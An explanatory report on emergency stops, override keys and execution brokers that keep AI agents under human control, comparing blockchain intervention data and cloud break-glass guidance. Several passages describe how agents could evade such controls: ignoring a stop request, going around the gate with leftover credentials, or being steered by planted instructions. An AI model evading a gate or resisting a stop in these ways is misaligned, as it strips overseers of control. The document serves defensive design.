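These examples support limiting what a stop does rather than slowing it down. Compound and Balancer generally leave withdrawals open during a pause, so that users' funds aren't locked in. The equivalent for an AI agent is to build a safe stopping point into each task, for example by having the agent finish or reverse its current database step before halting. The on-call engineer would also need a way to cut the agent off instantly, because a misbehaving agent might not stop when asked.

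A company also has to decide when a stopped system may resume. Perez surveyed 40 AI laws, standards and similar documents, and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping. None gave a complete account of when operation may resume. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including many people the order wasn't meant for. It restored access in stages and finished on July 1, after training a safeguard against the weakness the government had cited.

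Failure to stop is probably the more common problem. Perez had two language models classify incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the study. When agents were involved, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop them. But people may not press even an obvious button. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and he later died. A company should therefore make one named person on each shift responsible for stopping the agent, while still letting others stop it.

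Some repairs need wider powers immediately, and a fast stop won't restart the checkout. The best remedy is to finish the slow process before the emergency. Three key-holders could put a tested restart procedure through the full delay on an ordinary weekday, so that it is ready to use if the checkout fails at 2 a.m.

Nobody can prepare every repair in advance. For unprepared repairs, a very short delay can still be useful if people are already paying attention. In the model, if watchers notice misuse within a minute on average, the best delay is about six and a half minutes and the expected cost is $1,200 per request. This assumes the system alerts people who are awake and can understand the request. A delay that short achieves almost nothing if the alert goes to an unread inbox.

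When even six minutes is too long to wait, the company has to allow the repair at once and limit how long its effects last. The engineer might get permission to change the checkout's settings until 6 a.m., while any lasting change to the gate's rules still goes through the queue. Renewing the permission should need someone else's approval, because an engineer who could renew it alone could keep extending it every morning. Balancer's 2024 proposal mentions a similar problem, in which someone could lift a pause and reimpose it in a single transaction to restart its time limit.

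## Comparing fast and slow emergency powers by expected cost

A company that lets urgent repairs go ahead at once still has to decide who may authorize them. One engineer can act within minutes but is the easiest to deceive. A committee takes longer, and the company's full approval process may not finish until the next day. Elem and Talmon treat this as an engineering choice in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (February 2026). They compare kinds of emergency power to find the one with the lowest cost, and test their conclusions on 705 incidents in which blockchain projects or their users lost money.

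### Scope and authority

Elem and Talmon sort emergency powers by their scope and by who may use them. The scope can be a whole network, one digital asset, one service, one part of a service, or a single account. The authority to use a power comes from fixed signers, a delegated body such as a council, or a full vote.

In October 2022, the operators of BNB Chain contained a theft by stopping the entire network, including transactions unrelated to the theft. After thieves took about $220 million from the exchange Cetus in May 2025, the operators of the Sui blockchain blocked transactions from only two accounts. Sui's stakeholders then voted to recover the frozen money, with 90.9% of the stake in favor.

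An emergency power can be much broader than any one use of it. On October 30, 2026, the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, froze 8,426 ether and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens after a theft from the exchange Binance. According to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), the council temporarily changed a program on Ethereum, moved the stolen assets to a frozen address and changed the program back. This didn't affect anyone else's money, but the council could presumably move other people's money too by changing that program.

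Madhwal and colleagues warn against equating a narrow power to pause a system with an unrestricted power to rewrite it. Likewise, an emergency key may permit other actions even if its log contains only restarts.

### The formula

For an arrangement m, such as a single key or a committee, the expected cost is

cost(m) = S(m) + Σ P(h) × [T(m) × D(h) + B(m)], summed over every kind of incident h

S(m) is the standing cost of having the power, which the owner bears even if nothing goes wrong. P(h) is the probability of an incident of kind h, and D(h) is the damage it does per hour. T(m) is the number of hours people need to contain the incident under arrangement m. B(m) is the disruption their response causes everyone else.

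Suppose the company faces two kinds of incident in which the gate can't approve a repair. A checkout failure like the one at 2 a.m. has a 50% chance of happening in a given year and costs $10,000 an hour. A failure of the whole site has a 5% chance and costs $300,000 an hour. These numbers and those in the table are invented. The standing cost includes the expected loss from theft or misuse of the power.

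| Who may allow the repair | Response time | Disruption per use | Standing cost per year | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer with a key | 15 minutes | $20,000 | $50,000 | $66,000 |
| A committee | 45 minutes | $10,000 | $10,000 | $30,500 |
| The full approval process | 8 hours | $4,000 | $1,000 | $163,200 |

Each hour of response time adds 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.05 × $300,000, or $20,000, to the expected yearly cost. The committee's total is therefore $10,000 + 0.75 × $20,000 + 0.55 × $10,000 = $30,500.

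The committee has the lowest expected cost with these inputs. If outages did more than about 4.5 times as much damage per hour, the single key would be cheapest, and if they did less than about a twelfth as much, the full process would be.

Three-quarters of the expected damage comes from a failure of the whole site, although that is ten times less likely than a checkout failure. Elem and Talmon found a similar pattern in their data, where fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of the losses that intervention might have reduced. An average based on a few huge losses can change a lot when another occurs, so a company that has had only small outages may badly underestimate the value of a fast response.

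Elem and Talmon also say that the losses follow a power law, a curve in which very large losses are rare but not negligible. Their test of the fit gives p < 0.001, which in the usual form of that test is evidence against the curve. The losses are still highly concentrated, but the curve may be a poor guide to how large the next loss could be.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that damage builds up steadily, so containing an incident twice as fast halves the loss. This is reasonable for a checkout that can't take payments, but less so for a theft, because a thief may take everything at once. Legitimate Intervention Framework's *Efficiency & Success*, part of the dataset's website, gives this as the reason responders saved, on average, none of the money in attacks on bridges between blockchains. An AI agent that deletes a database would also do its damage too quickly for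 a faster committee to help.

Elem and Talmon measure response time from the first credible alert. Their measure would therefore exclude the six days before anyone noticed the Ronin theft, even though that delay mattered more than how quickly anyone acted afterward.

The disruption term is also hard to use as written. Elem and Talmon count it once per incident, arguing that a three-hour pause is not three times as disruptive as a one-hour pause. But they suggest estimating it by dividing a service's daily trading volume by the 1,440 minutes in a day, which gives the disruption from a single minute. Before an adjustment for users' attitudes, stopping a service that trades $1.44 billion a day would cost $1 million, whether the pause lasted ten minutes or a week. A company would do better to estimate how long its response will last and what each hour will cost.

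A more serious omission is that the formula uses the same P(h) for every arrangement, even though the arrangement affects how likely an incident is. A single key is easier to steal than a committee's approval, as the earlier k-of-n calculation showed. The law firm Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* notes that two of the largest thefts of 2026, from Drift and Kelp DAO, exploited weak points in governance rather than simply flaws in code. The formula can account for this risk only through the standing cost.

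### Putting a price on the standing cost

Elem and Talmon calculate the standing cost without estimating the chance of theft. They assume that people value a project less if someone can override its rules, and they multiply three numbers:

S(m) = market value × discount rate × (1 − sentiment)

A program scored the words in 271 online posts as positive or negative, giving each post a sentiment score from −1 to +1. The average was +0.028, which Elem and Talmon take as a sign that communities tend to accept emergency interventions.

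That average is too close to zero to support a strong conclusion. It is also an average of ten groups of posts, and weighting every post equally gives about +0.007. More than half the posts came from general Twitter discussions rather than debates about specific interventions. Posts about recovering money averaged +0.236, while those about pausing systems averaged −0.128. People may be pleased to get their money back without wanting anyone to have the power that made it possible.

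The discount rate affects the standing cost more than sentiment does, but nobody has measured that rate. Sentiment would change the standing cost by a factor of about 1.7 between the most and least favorable of the ten groups, while raising the discount rate from 0.5% to 5% would change it tenfold. The dataset's creator asks readers of *Legitimate Overrides*, a forum post that introduced the dataset, what rate each mechanism should carry. Elem and Talmon say their data confirm that sentiment changes the standing cost, but they built sentiment into the formula and did not test whether it changed a project's value.

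Indirect market evidence doesn't provide a rate either. Madhwal and colleagues compared organizations governed by token holders and found no robust link between concentrated voting power and a token's market value after accounting for the number of delegates. Investors may still care about overrides, since voting power differs from emergency power.

A company with an AI gate has no token price to discount, and its standing cost consists of things it can try to estimate, such as the chance that someone steals the key, the damage a thief could do, and the pay of people who must be reachable at night.

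### What happened in 705 incidents

Elem and Talmon excluded ten collapses that no emergency power could have prevented, such as that of the exchange FTX, and 94 other cases, including frauds and flaws that nobody could have paused. The remaining 601 incidents, in which someone might have intervened, caused losses of $9.6 billion. Someone did intervene in 130 of them, and Elem and Talmon verified the timing, authority and outcome of 52 of those interventions.

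| Who intervened | Cases | Median time to contain | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed signers | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Delegated body | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The 38.0% success rate is the average share of the money at risk that the signers' interventions saved, not the share of interventions that worked. According to Legitimate Intervention Framework, most interventions saved either more than 80% of the money or less than 20%, so few were close to the average.

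Elem and Talmon conclude that delegated bodies are the best compromise because they act much faster than a vote without giving a few signers unchecked power. This is plausible, but the difference in success, 16 percentage points, is weak evidence for it. If outcomes are close to all or nothing, groups of 38 and nine would have to differ by about 36 points to stand out clearly from chance.

The incidents also weren't assigned to the groups at random. Signers often act first, while money is still being lost, and a council may handle larger or better-understood cases. Any difference in success could therefore come from the incidents rather than from who responded.

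The votes have the highest success rate largely because of the cases they handled, which Elem and Talmon acknowledge were mostly recoveries and mixed cases. A vote can safely take weeks if the money is already frozen. On Sui, the operators had frozen the thieves' accounts before the vote authorized the recovery. The Gnosis blockchain's community voted to recover $9.4 million that an earlier freeze had kept in place.

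The money frozen on Arbitrum could add another misleading success. On November 5, Binance asked for its release and estimated that the process would take about 49 days. By December, the vote had reached its minimum turnout, with 160.6 million tokens in favor, above the required 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). If Binance gets everything back, a table like the one above could show the vote as having saved 100% of the frozen money, although the council had stopped the thieves weeks earlier.

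Because there are only five votes, small changes in classification also matter. Elem and Talmon moved two cases out of this group in a revision. The project's website lists the votes' success as 73.2% on one page and as 77% in Legitimate Intervention Framework's *Legitimate Overrides*. It also lists the median response time for delegated bodies as four hours on one page and 60 to 90 minutes on others.

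The figures for speed are no more reliable. The website reports that interventions within an hour saved 82.5% of the money on average, while those after 24 hours saved 10.9%. But the forum post gives the same two percentages as the success rates for 2025 and 2024. The website's figures are based on 157 successful interventions, more than the 130 in the study. The 82.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with the signers' results. At least half of the signers' interventions took about 30 minutes or less. If those had saved 82.5% on average, the signers' overall average would have been at least 41%, even if every slower intervention had saved nothing.

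Selection may distort the results further, because successful interventions are more likely to become public, as Legitimate Intervention Framework acknowledges. Many of its response times are also estimates from blockchain timestamps. The paper reports 67.6% success for signers in the full set of 130 and concludes that the case for fast authorities is stronger than the 52 cases suggest. Elsewhere, it uses 67.6% for "technical containment", which it separates from the share of money saved. Signers may therefore have stopped many attacks after most of the money was gone.

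The data support the expectation that speed helps while money is still leaving. They also support the obvious ranking of signers, councils and votes by speed, but a designer can't use them to predict how successful each will be.

### Using the idea for AI gates

Most of the powers in the study freeze something, whereas a maintenance override permits something, and a wrong permission usually does more lasting harm than a wrong stop. For an override, the formula therefore needs a separate term:

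cost of wrong use = expected wrong uses per year × average loss from each

In the 2 a.m. example, the single key's standing cost of $50,000 might come entirely from this term, with a 2.5% yearly chance of a wrong use that costs $2 million. If the key could only restart the checkout, so that a wrong use cost $100,000, the term would fall to $2,500.

The company could give that narrow key to the on-call engineer and leave wider repairs to the committee. Suppose a restart fixes the checkout in 15 minutes and causes $2,000 of disruption, while the committee still handles failures of the whole site. The expected yearly cost would be:

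- $12,500 for keeping both powers
- $2,250 for checkout failures
- $11,750 for failures of the whole site

The total is $26,500, or $4,000 less than with the committee alone. Legitimate Intervention Framework's *Strategic Framework* recommends a similar sequence for blockchains: a quick, narrow response first, then an accountable body, and finally a vote.

The stronger reason to keep an AI gate's emergency powers narrow is that this limits what a mistaken engineer, a thief or the agent can do. The measured success rates offer weaker support. In the 52 interventions, those aimed at an account or part of a service saved an average of 43.5%, compared with 40.4% for those aimed at a whole service or network. This small difference is consistent with the view that a narrow response needn't be less effective.

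Narrow powers can fail to stop an attack, though. During the Balancer attack in November 2025, the operators of the Sonic blockchain froze the suspected attacker's accounts within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but the attacker signed permissions that let a different account move the money, and 78.5% of it was lost. A company that blocks one of an agent's tools during an incident should check whether another tool can do the same.

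A named body is useful for AI gates too, because it settles in advance who may decide and who will be accountable for the decision. Elem advised the Gnosis community to publish its criteria for intervention before any incident, with a threshold for each. Before anyone asks for an override, the company could likewise write down how long the checkout must be down to justify one and which repairs the committee may allow. The committee would then have less to argue about at 2 a.m., and a reviewer could compare its decision with the rule.

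The company would have to supply its own numbers, such as outage costs based on past sales. The standing cost will remain uncertain, so it may be easier to find the value that would change the choice. In the example, a key that could make every repair would be cheaper than the committee only if its standing cost were below $14,500 a year. If a wrong use would cost $2 million, the company would have to believe the yearly chance of one was below about 0.7% to prefer the key.

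## Keeping the key away from the agent and closing it after use

A company can reduce wrong uses of an emergency key by keeping it out of the AI agent's reach, and can limit the harm they do by making each use expire. A broker, the only service with the power to change the system, can do both for an agent's ordinary changes. *Sovereign Execution Broker*, a June 2026 paper by Jun He and Deying Yu, describes a detailed design and reports tests of a prototype on AWS and Kubernetes.

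### How a broker carries out a restart

Suppose it is an ordinary afternoon, the approval service is working, and the operations agent wants to restart the checkout. The agent holds no standing credential for production, so it has to go through the broker:

1. The agent proposes the restart to an admission service, which acts as the permission gate. If the service approves, it signs a certificate that gives the exact action, its target and settings, how long the approval lasts, and the state of the system at that moment.
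2. The agent's software sends the certificate and the restart request to the broker.
3. The broker checks both. If any check fails, it refuses and records the reason.
4. If every check passes, the broker marks the certificate as used and obtains a credential that covers only this restart.
5. The broker performs the restart and adds a signed record of the result to its log.

He and Yu write the combined check as a formula. With words in place of their symbols, it is

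V = signature ∧ match ∧ time ∧ policy ∧ revocation ∧ drift ∧ reuse ∧ scope

The sign ∧ means "and", so the broker acts only if all eight parts are true.

| Check | True if |
|---|---|
| Signature | The admission service really signed the certificate |
| Match | The request has the same action, target and settings as the certificate |
| Time | The certificate hasn't expired |
| Policy | The company's rules haven't changed since the approval |
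| Revocation | Nobody has canceled outstanding certificates since the approval |
| Drift | The system is still close enough to its state at the approval |
| Reuse | Nobody has used the certificate before |
| Scope | The target system, or a program in front of it, can enforce the approved limits |

Each certificate records a counter's value at the time of approval. During an attack, security staff can raise the counter to cancel every older certificate at once.

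The drift check compares the parts of the system that matter to the action:

distance(state at approval, state now) ≤ ε

With the tolerance ε set to zero, any background change to the target led to a refusal, which happened to 4.2% of requests in a simulated workload. The rate would probably be higher during an outage, when several people and programs are changing the same system. A company that sets ε too low could force its engineers to seek the same approval repeatedly during an outage.

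The broker's credential lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes and 15 minutes on AWS, the shortest period AWS allows. Raising the counter stops the broker from issuing new credentials but doesn't cancel one already issued. Someone who steals an AWS credential may therefore be able to use it for up to 15 minutes, though only within its narrow scope.

### Measured delays and fault tests

The broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a change on Kubernetes (at most 47.1 in 99% of trials) and 136.9 milliseconds to a firewall change on AWS (at most 284.1 in 99% of trials). Most of the delay came from looking up the system's current state and obtaining the credential. These figures exclude the admission service and any human approval, but they suggest that an engineer in a hurry would save almost no time by bypassing the broker itself.

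He and Yu also ran 1,000 test cases in each of nine faulty scenarios, such as a reused certificate, an altered setting or lost contact with the revocation service. The broker refused every request. When they raised the revocation counter, the broker took an average of 2.6 seconds, and at most 5.2 seconds, to start refusing older certificates.

A crash at the wrong moment could make a broker repeat an action, which matters far more for a payment than for a restart. He and Yu caused 50 crashes. In the 25 before the broker contacted the target system, nothing changed. In the other 25, the recovery program used a unique label on each request to check whether the action had happened, and it recorded every outcome correctly without repeating any action. If the target system doesn't support this check, the broker treats the certificate as used and the agent needs a new approval.

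These results are good evidence that the checks work as designed, but the designers chose the faults and simulated the network cuts and database crashes. No one else attacked the prototype with faults of their own, and none of the nine scenarios gave the agent an emergency credential.

### What the guarantee assumes

He and Yu state a theorem that an untrusted agent can't change production unless its request passes the combined check. Their proof sketch considers each way a forbidden change might get through and shows that something blocks it. Seven of the eight checks, all except the policy check, block most of these routes, but none of them stops an agent that goes straight to production without contacting the broker. For that case, the proof assumes that the agent has no standing credential of its own and that production accepts changes only from the broker and the holders of credentials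 the broker issues.

The theorem doesn't cover overrides, which a human operator signs under a separate policy, so it doesn't guarantee that an override is safe or that an emergency exists.

The company has to keep both assumptions true. An emergency key left in the agent's notes breaks the first, and an old deployment password that production still accepts breaks the second. The broker's log would show neither problem, because requests made with either credential would never reach the broker.

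Credentials are often within an agent's reach. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. Of these servers, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. In a 2025 attack on Nx, a software-building tool, malicious versions of the package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malware also used AI tools already installed on those machines to search for secrets.

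*aiAuthZ* (2026) ranks three ways to stop an agent from going around a gate. The weakest is a program that scans the agent's configuration for tools that overlap with the gate's. A stronger one is to put the agent on a closed network whose only exit is the gate. The strongest is to keep all secrets on the gate, so an agent that finds another route has nothing to log in with.

An agent still needs some credential to contact the broker. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests separating proof of identity from permission to act. The agent's credential would then prove only which program is making the request, so a thief who copied it could make requests but couldn't change anything.

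AWS similarly recommends giving agents their own identities and configuring roles meant for people so that agents can't assume them. This stops an agent that requests the emergency role with its own identity, but not one that has found an engineer's password.

Ganesan proposes keeping each key in secure hardware so that nobody can copy it. For a risky action, a person would approve the exact request with a passkey, a login key stored on a device such as a phone. Malicious text might still cause the agent to ask for approval, but the agent couldn't supply it. Ganesan hasn't built the full system, and the design doesn't cover an attacker with administrator rights on the machine or a person who knowingly approves something harmful.

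### One override from request to repair

At 2 a.m., the approval service is down but the broker still works. The engineer signs an emergency request that names the restart, the checkout service and the incident number. The broker verifies the signature, confirms that the emergency policy allows restarts, and obtains a credential that works only for that service and expires in 15 minutes.

The log should name the person who made the request, which is difficult with shared emergency accounts. AWS's *Break-glass access for Amazon EKS when federated identity fails*, a guide to emergency access for Kubernetes clusters, requires an engineer to have completed a second login check within the past hour. The system also attaches the engineer's own username to the session, and the engineer can't substitute a colleague's. But the guide's emergency role usually controls the whole cluster, since the fault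 could be anywhere. A company that can predict some of its emergencies can offer a narrower credential first and require several approvals for the wider one.

As soon as the broker issues the credential, an alert should go to someone who isn't working on the outage. Colleagues on the incident call expect an override and may dismiss the alert, and an intruder may be on the same call. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* recommends notifying the security team of activity outside a recorded incident. Microsoft recommends an alert for every sign-in to an emergency account. AWS's rule produces fewer alerts but would miss a thief who waits for a real outage. For a key that people use a few times a year, an alert on every use adds little work.

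The engineer restarts the checkout and then makes a test payment, because the restart could finish without an error while payments continue to fail. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, stress that a completed command doesn't prove that a service has recovered. They also warn that an agent's memory of a past approval must not authorize a later action. If the operations agent stores a note that the engineer allowed tonight's restart, it should still have to ask before the next one.

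The credential expires fifteen minutes after the broker issues it, so nobody has to remember to withdraw it. Sky Mavis and Axie DAO failed to withdraw their leftover permission. But expiry doesn't undo anything the engineer did with the credential, so the company should compare its lists of accounts, credentials and access rules from before and after the override, and remove anything temporary.

If someone reads an emergency password from a sealed envelope, the company should change it the same day and test the new one, because other people may have seen the old password and it may remain in a computer's history. If the emergency key never left a hardware device, it may be enough to return the device to its safe and confirm that it still works.

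Later that week, someone who neither requested nor approved the override should review it. Under Microsoft's guidance, reviewers decide whether the use was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, then compare the person's actions with what the emergency allowed. In the payments case, the reviewer would look for signs of the outage in data from before the request and check that the engineer restarted only the checkout.

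The last job is to repair whatever made the override necessary, in this case the approval service. Unless a named person has a deadline for this work, the same fault will leave another engineer needing the key. AWS warns against widening an agent's permissions in response to errors without asking whether it should have had that access, because nobody revokes these grants afterward. That warning applies to giving the agent a permanent permission instead of repairing the service.

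### When the emergency route fails too

This sequence works only if the broker is running, because the broker checks the override. If the broker and the approval service are both down, the engineer needs a credential that production accepts directly. Because this credential is an exception to the rule that every change goes through the broker, the company should keep it offline, away from the agent, and use it only when the broker can't respond.

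Testing the emergency key on a quiet day shows only that it works when other systems are working. Suppose it works in 99% of such tests, but one in five failures of the gate also takes down the login service that the key depends on. The key would then work in about 79% of real emergencies (0.8 × 0.99). The company could improve that figure more by making the key independent of the login service than by running more tests.

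According to Facebook (2021), engineers doing routine maintenance on October 4, 2021, issued a command to measure the capacity of the network that links the company's data centers. The command instead disconnected them all. Facebook had a tool meant to block such mistakes, but a bug kept it from stopping the command.

The disconnection then caused a second failure. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate website names into the numeric addresses that computers use, were configured to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centers. When they withdrew, nobody outside could find Facebook. Many of the internal tools that engineers use to diagnose outages also relied on DNS and stopped working.

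Facebook had a separate network for reaching its equipment in an emergency, but it was also down. Facebook didn't explain why in its account of the outage. Engineers had to travel to the data centers, where strict security made it slow to enter the buildings and modify the machines. Data Center Dynamics reports that the outage lasted seven hours and that employees were locked out of their offices and couldn't use the company's security login.

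Facebook still thought slower recovery from a rare failure was worth it for better security every day. That may be right for data center locks, because weakening them would help intruders all year. But it doesn't justify every obstacle to recovery, since keeping a diagnostic tool usable without DNS wouldn't necessarily help an intruder get in.

Cloudflare had a similar dependency. It protects its own infrastructure with its own security products, so an outage across its network can cut off the tools needed to repair the network. The company said in December 2025 that such circular dependencies had slowed its recovery from that autumn's outages, and promised to remove them or provide a fast way to bypass them.

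Cloudflare's engineers then listed the tools they needed to see what was happening, find faults and change production. Cloudflare says they built its backup routes with emergency scripts and proxies (programs that relay requests). Automated checks keep the routes working. Small teams practiced before the large drill in April 2026. The company also set up a separate team to keep customers informed so the engineers can work on the repair. Its account describes drills but no real outage in which staff relied on the new routes, so their value in an emergency is still uncertain.

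AWS's guide for Kubernetes clusters requires that the emergency route share no dependency with the ordinary one. The emergency route uses AWS's own login service instead of the company's usual one. Staff create the emergency role in advance, because an outage might prevent them from creating it later. The guide adds that valid credentials are useless without a network connection to the cluster, which it calls the most commonly missed requirement.

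An emergency route is independent only of particular failures, though. The route in that guide would still work if an outside login service failed, but not if AWS's did. AWS also describes a simpler route that works when its own sign-in product fails but still needs the customer's outside login service. A company should choose which failures its emergency route must withstand and trace everything the route needs in each, including the phone that receives the login code and the website that holds the instructions.

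### What Microsoft and AWS recommend

Microsoft publishes advice on emergency accounts, which let administrators back in when they can't log in normally. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* covers runbooks, which are written instructions for doing by hand what a failed agent used to do.

| | Microsoft's emergency accounts | AWS's runbooks for failed agents |
|---|---|---|
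| Storage | Login devices in fireproof safes in separate places | A place that doesn't depend on the agents, plus offline copies |
| Authentication | A passkey or certificate, unlike the administrators' usual method | The runbook lists the credentials that staff will need |
| Monitoring | An alert for every sign-in and a review after every use | An alert that tells staff when to take over from the agents |
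| Drills | At least every 90 days | A walk-through every quarter and a full drill twice a year |

The operations team needs both an emergency account and a good runbook. An engineer who has always let the agent restart the checkout needs the account to log in and the runbook to know the steps. AWS suggests writing down exactly when people should take over, for example when more than half of an agent's actions have failed for 15 minutes. The engineer then doesn't have to argue about whether the situation is bad enough.

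Microsoft's emergency accounts are standing credentials with very broad powers. Microsoft advises companies to keep at least two, make their administrator role permanently active, and exempt them from any access policy that could block a sign-in. It gives the example of a company that requires approval to activate an administrator role but names no approvers. Active administrators are the approvers by default, so if none are active, nobody can approve a request and the whole company is locked out.

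AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* recommends temporary extra permissions for most incidents and reserves break-glass access for failures of the ordinary login system. Even during such a failure, an engineer in the Kubernetes design uses a permanent login only to get a temporary session. The permanent login still needs protection, but a session left open on a laptop expires on its own. This seems the better arrangement for an AI gate if the service that issues the sessions is likely to keep working during the outage. Otherwise, a permanent key in a safe may be the only option that works.

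### Which advice has evidence behind it

The best-supported advice is to keep emergency access independent of the failed system. Facebook and Cloudflare both describe outages in which shared dependencies slowed repairs, and neither company benefited from admitting it. Thefts such as the Nx attack support keeping reusable credentials away from agents and the programs around them. The Ronin theft went unnoticed for six days, which shows why alerts matter, although they help only if someone acts on them.

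A passkey works only on the website it was created for, and the browser identifies the site, so a fake login page can't collect anything useful. This is the main reason to prefer a passkey to a password, and it is sound even without a trial involving emergency accounts.

The evidence for drills is weaker. Facebook credits years of rehearsals, in which it deliberately took services or whole regions offline, with helping it restart safely in 2021. It had to bring data centers back gradually because a sudden surge could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. But it had never rehearsed losing its whole network, and we can't know how the restart would have gone without the drills. AWS reports that a payment technology company tested its emergency route in more than 50 accounts before a large migration and then had no lockouts. The migration therefore didn't test the route in a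 real emergency.

AWS's guide also recommends testing that the key fails when it should, for example without the second login check. A test that only confirms the key works would not show whether unauthorized people can use it too.

The intervals between drills are professional custom. Neither Microsoft nor AWS gives data to show that 90 days is better than 60 or 180. A company can estimate its own interval. If an emergency key breaks unnoticed at an average rate of λ times a year, and staff test and repair it every D years, the chance that it is broken at a random moment is roughly

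λD / 2

This works as long as λD is small. For a key that breaks once every two years on average, testing every 90 days leaves about a 6% chance that it is broken when the engineer needs it. Testing every six months leaves about 12%, and testing monthly about 2%. The company can estimate λ from how often its drills find a broken key.

Rules about replacing passwords also seem to come from custom, because Microsoft's own pages are inconsistent. Its main guidance calls for passkeys or certificates that don't expire. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* instead recommends random passwords that take several people to retrieve, replaced every 90 days, with at least one account exempt from a second login check. That check is mandatory in the main guidance, so the exemption may be out of date. Replacing a key makes sense after someone has used or seen it, but replacing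 an untouched hardware key every three months mostly creates opportunities for mistakes.

### Whether a broker adds a new weak point

A broker outage would block every change by every agent, as He and Yu acknowledge. Their prototype runs three copies of the broker, but all three use the same database and revocation service, so the extra copies don't remove the risk. If the broker loses contact with the revocation service, it refuses all changes within about five seconds.

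A check can also fail by letting through something it should block, as Facebook's did. An outside expert quoted in Communications of the ACM was alarmed that the audit tool could be a single point of failure. A broker with a bug in its matching check could run a deletion when the certificate covers only a restart. Limits in the target system reduce this risk, because a credential that covers only restarts could not be used to delete anything. These limits don't help if the admission service approves a harmful request, because the broker enforces the approval without checking whether it was wise.

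The more serious worry is that an attacker could capture the broker, which holds powers that many agents would otherwise hold separately. A rough comparison helps. Suppose n agents each hold a key to an equal share of the company's systems, attackers have a yearly chance p of stealing each key, and losing control of everything would cost L. The expected yearly loss is

n × p × L/n = pL

If attackers have a chance q of capturing the broker, the expected loss is qL. The broker is therefore the better choice on average if it is harder to capture than a single agent. It usually should be, because agents read web pages, emails and logs that attackers can fill with instructions, while a broker reads only structured requests. The case for the broker is stronger if the agents' keys reach more than their share of the systems, as the role in the AWS Kiro incident did.

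But comparing average losses leaves out the worst case. Stealing one agent's key would cause a loss of L/n, while capturing the broker could cause a loss of L. A company that couldn't survive losing everything could run separate brokers for payments, customer records and other systems, each without access to the rest. It should also require several people to approve any change to a broker's code or emergency policy, since He and Yu don't assume administrators are trustworthy.

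A captured broker could also falsify its own log. Ganesan's design makes old records hard to alter by including in each one a fingerprint of the record before it and regularly sending the latest fingerprint to an outside service. Deleting or editing a record that those fingerprints cover then leaves a mismatch. An attacker could still add false records after capturing the broker, so the company should compare the broker's log with the target systems' own records. A deletion that appears in the payments database's log but not in the broker's would mean somebody had found another way in.
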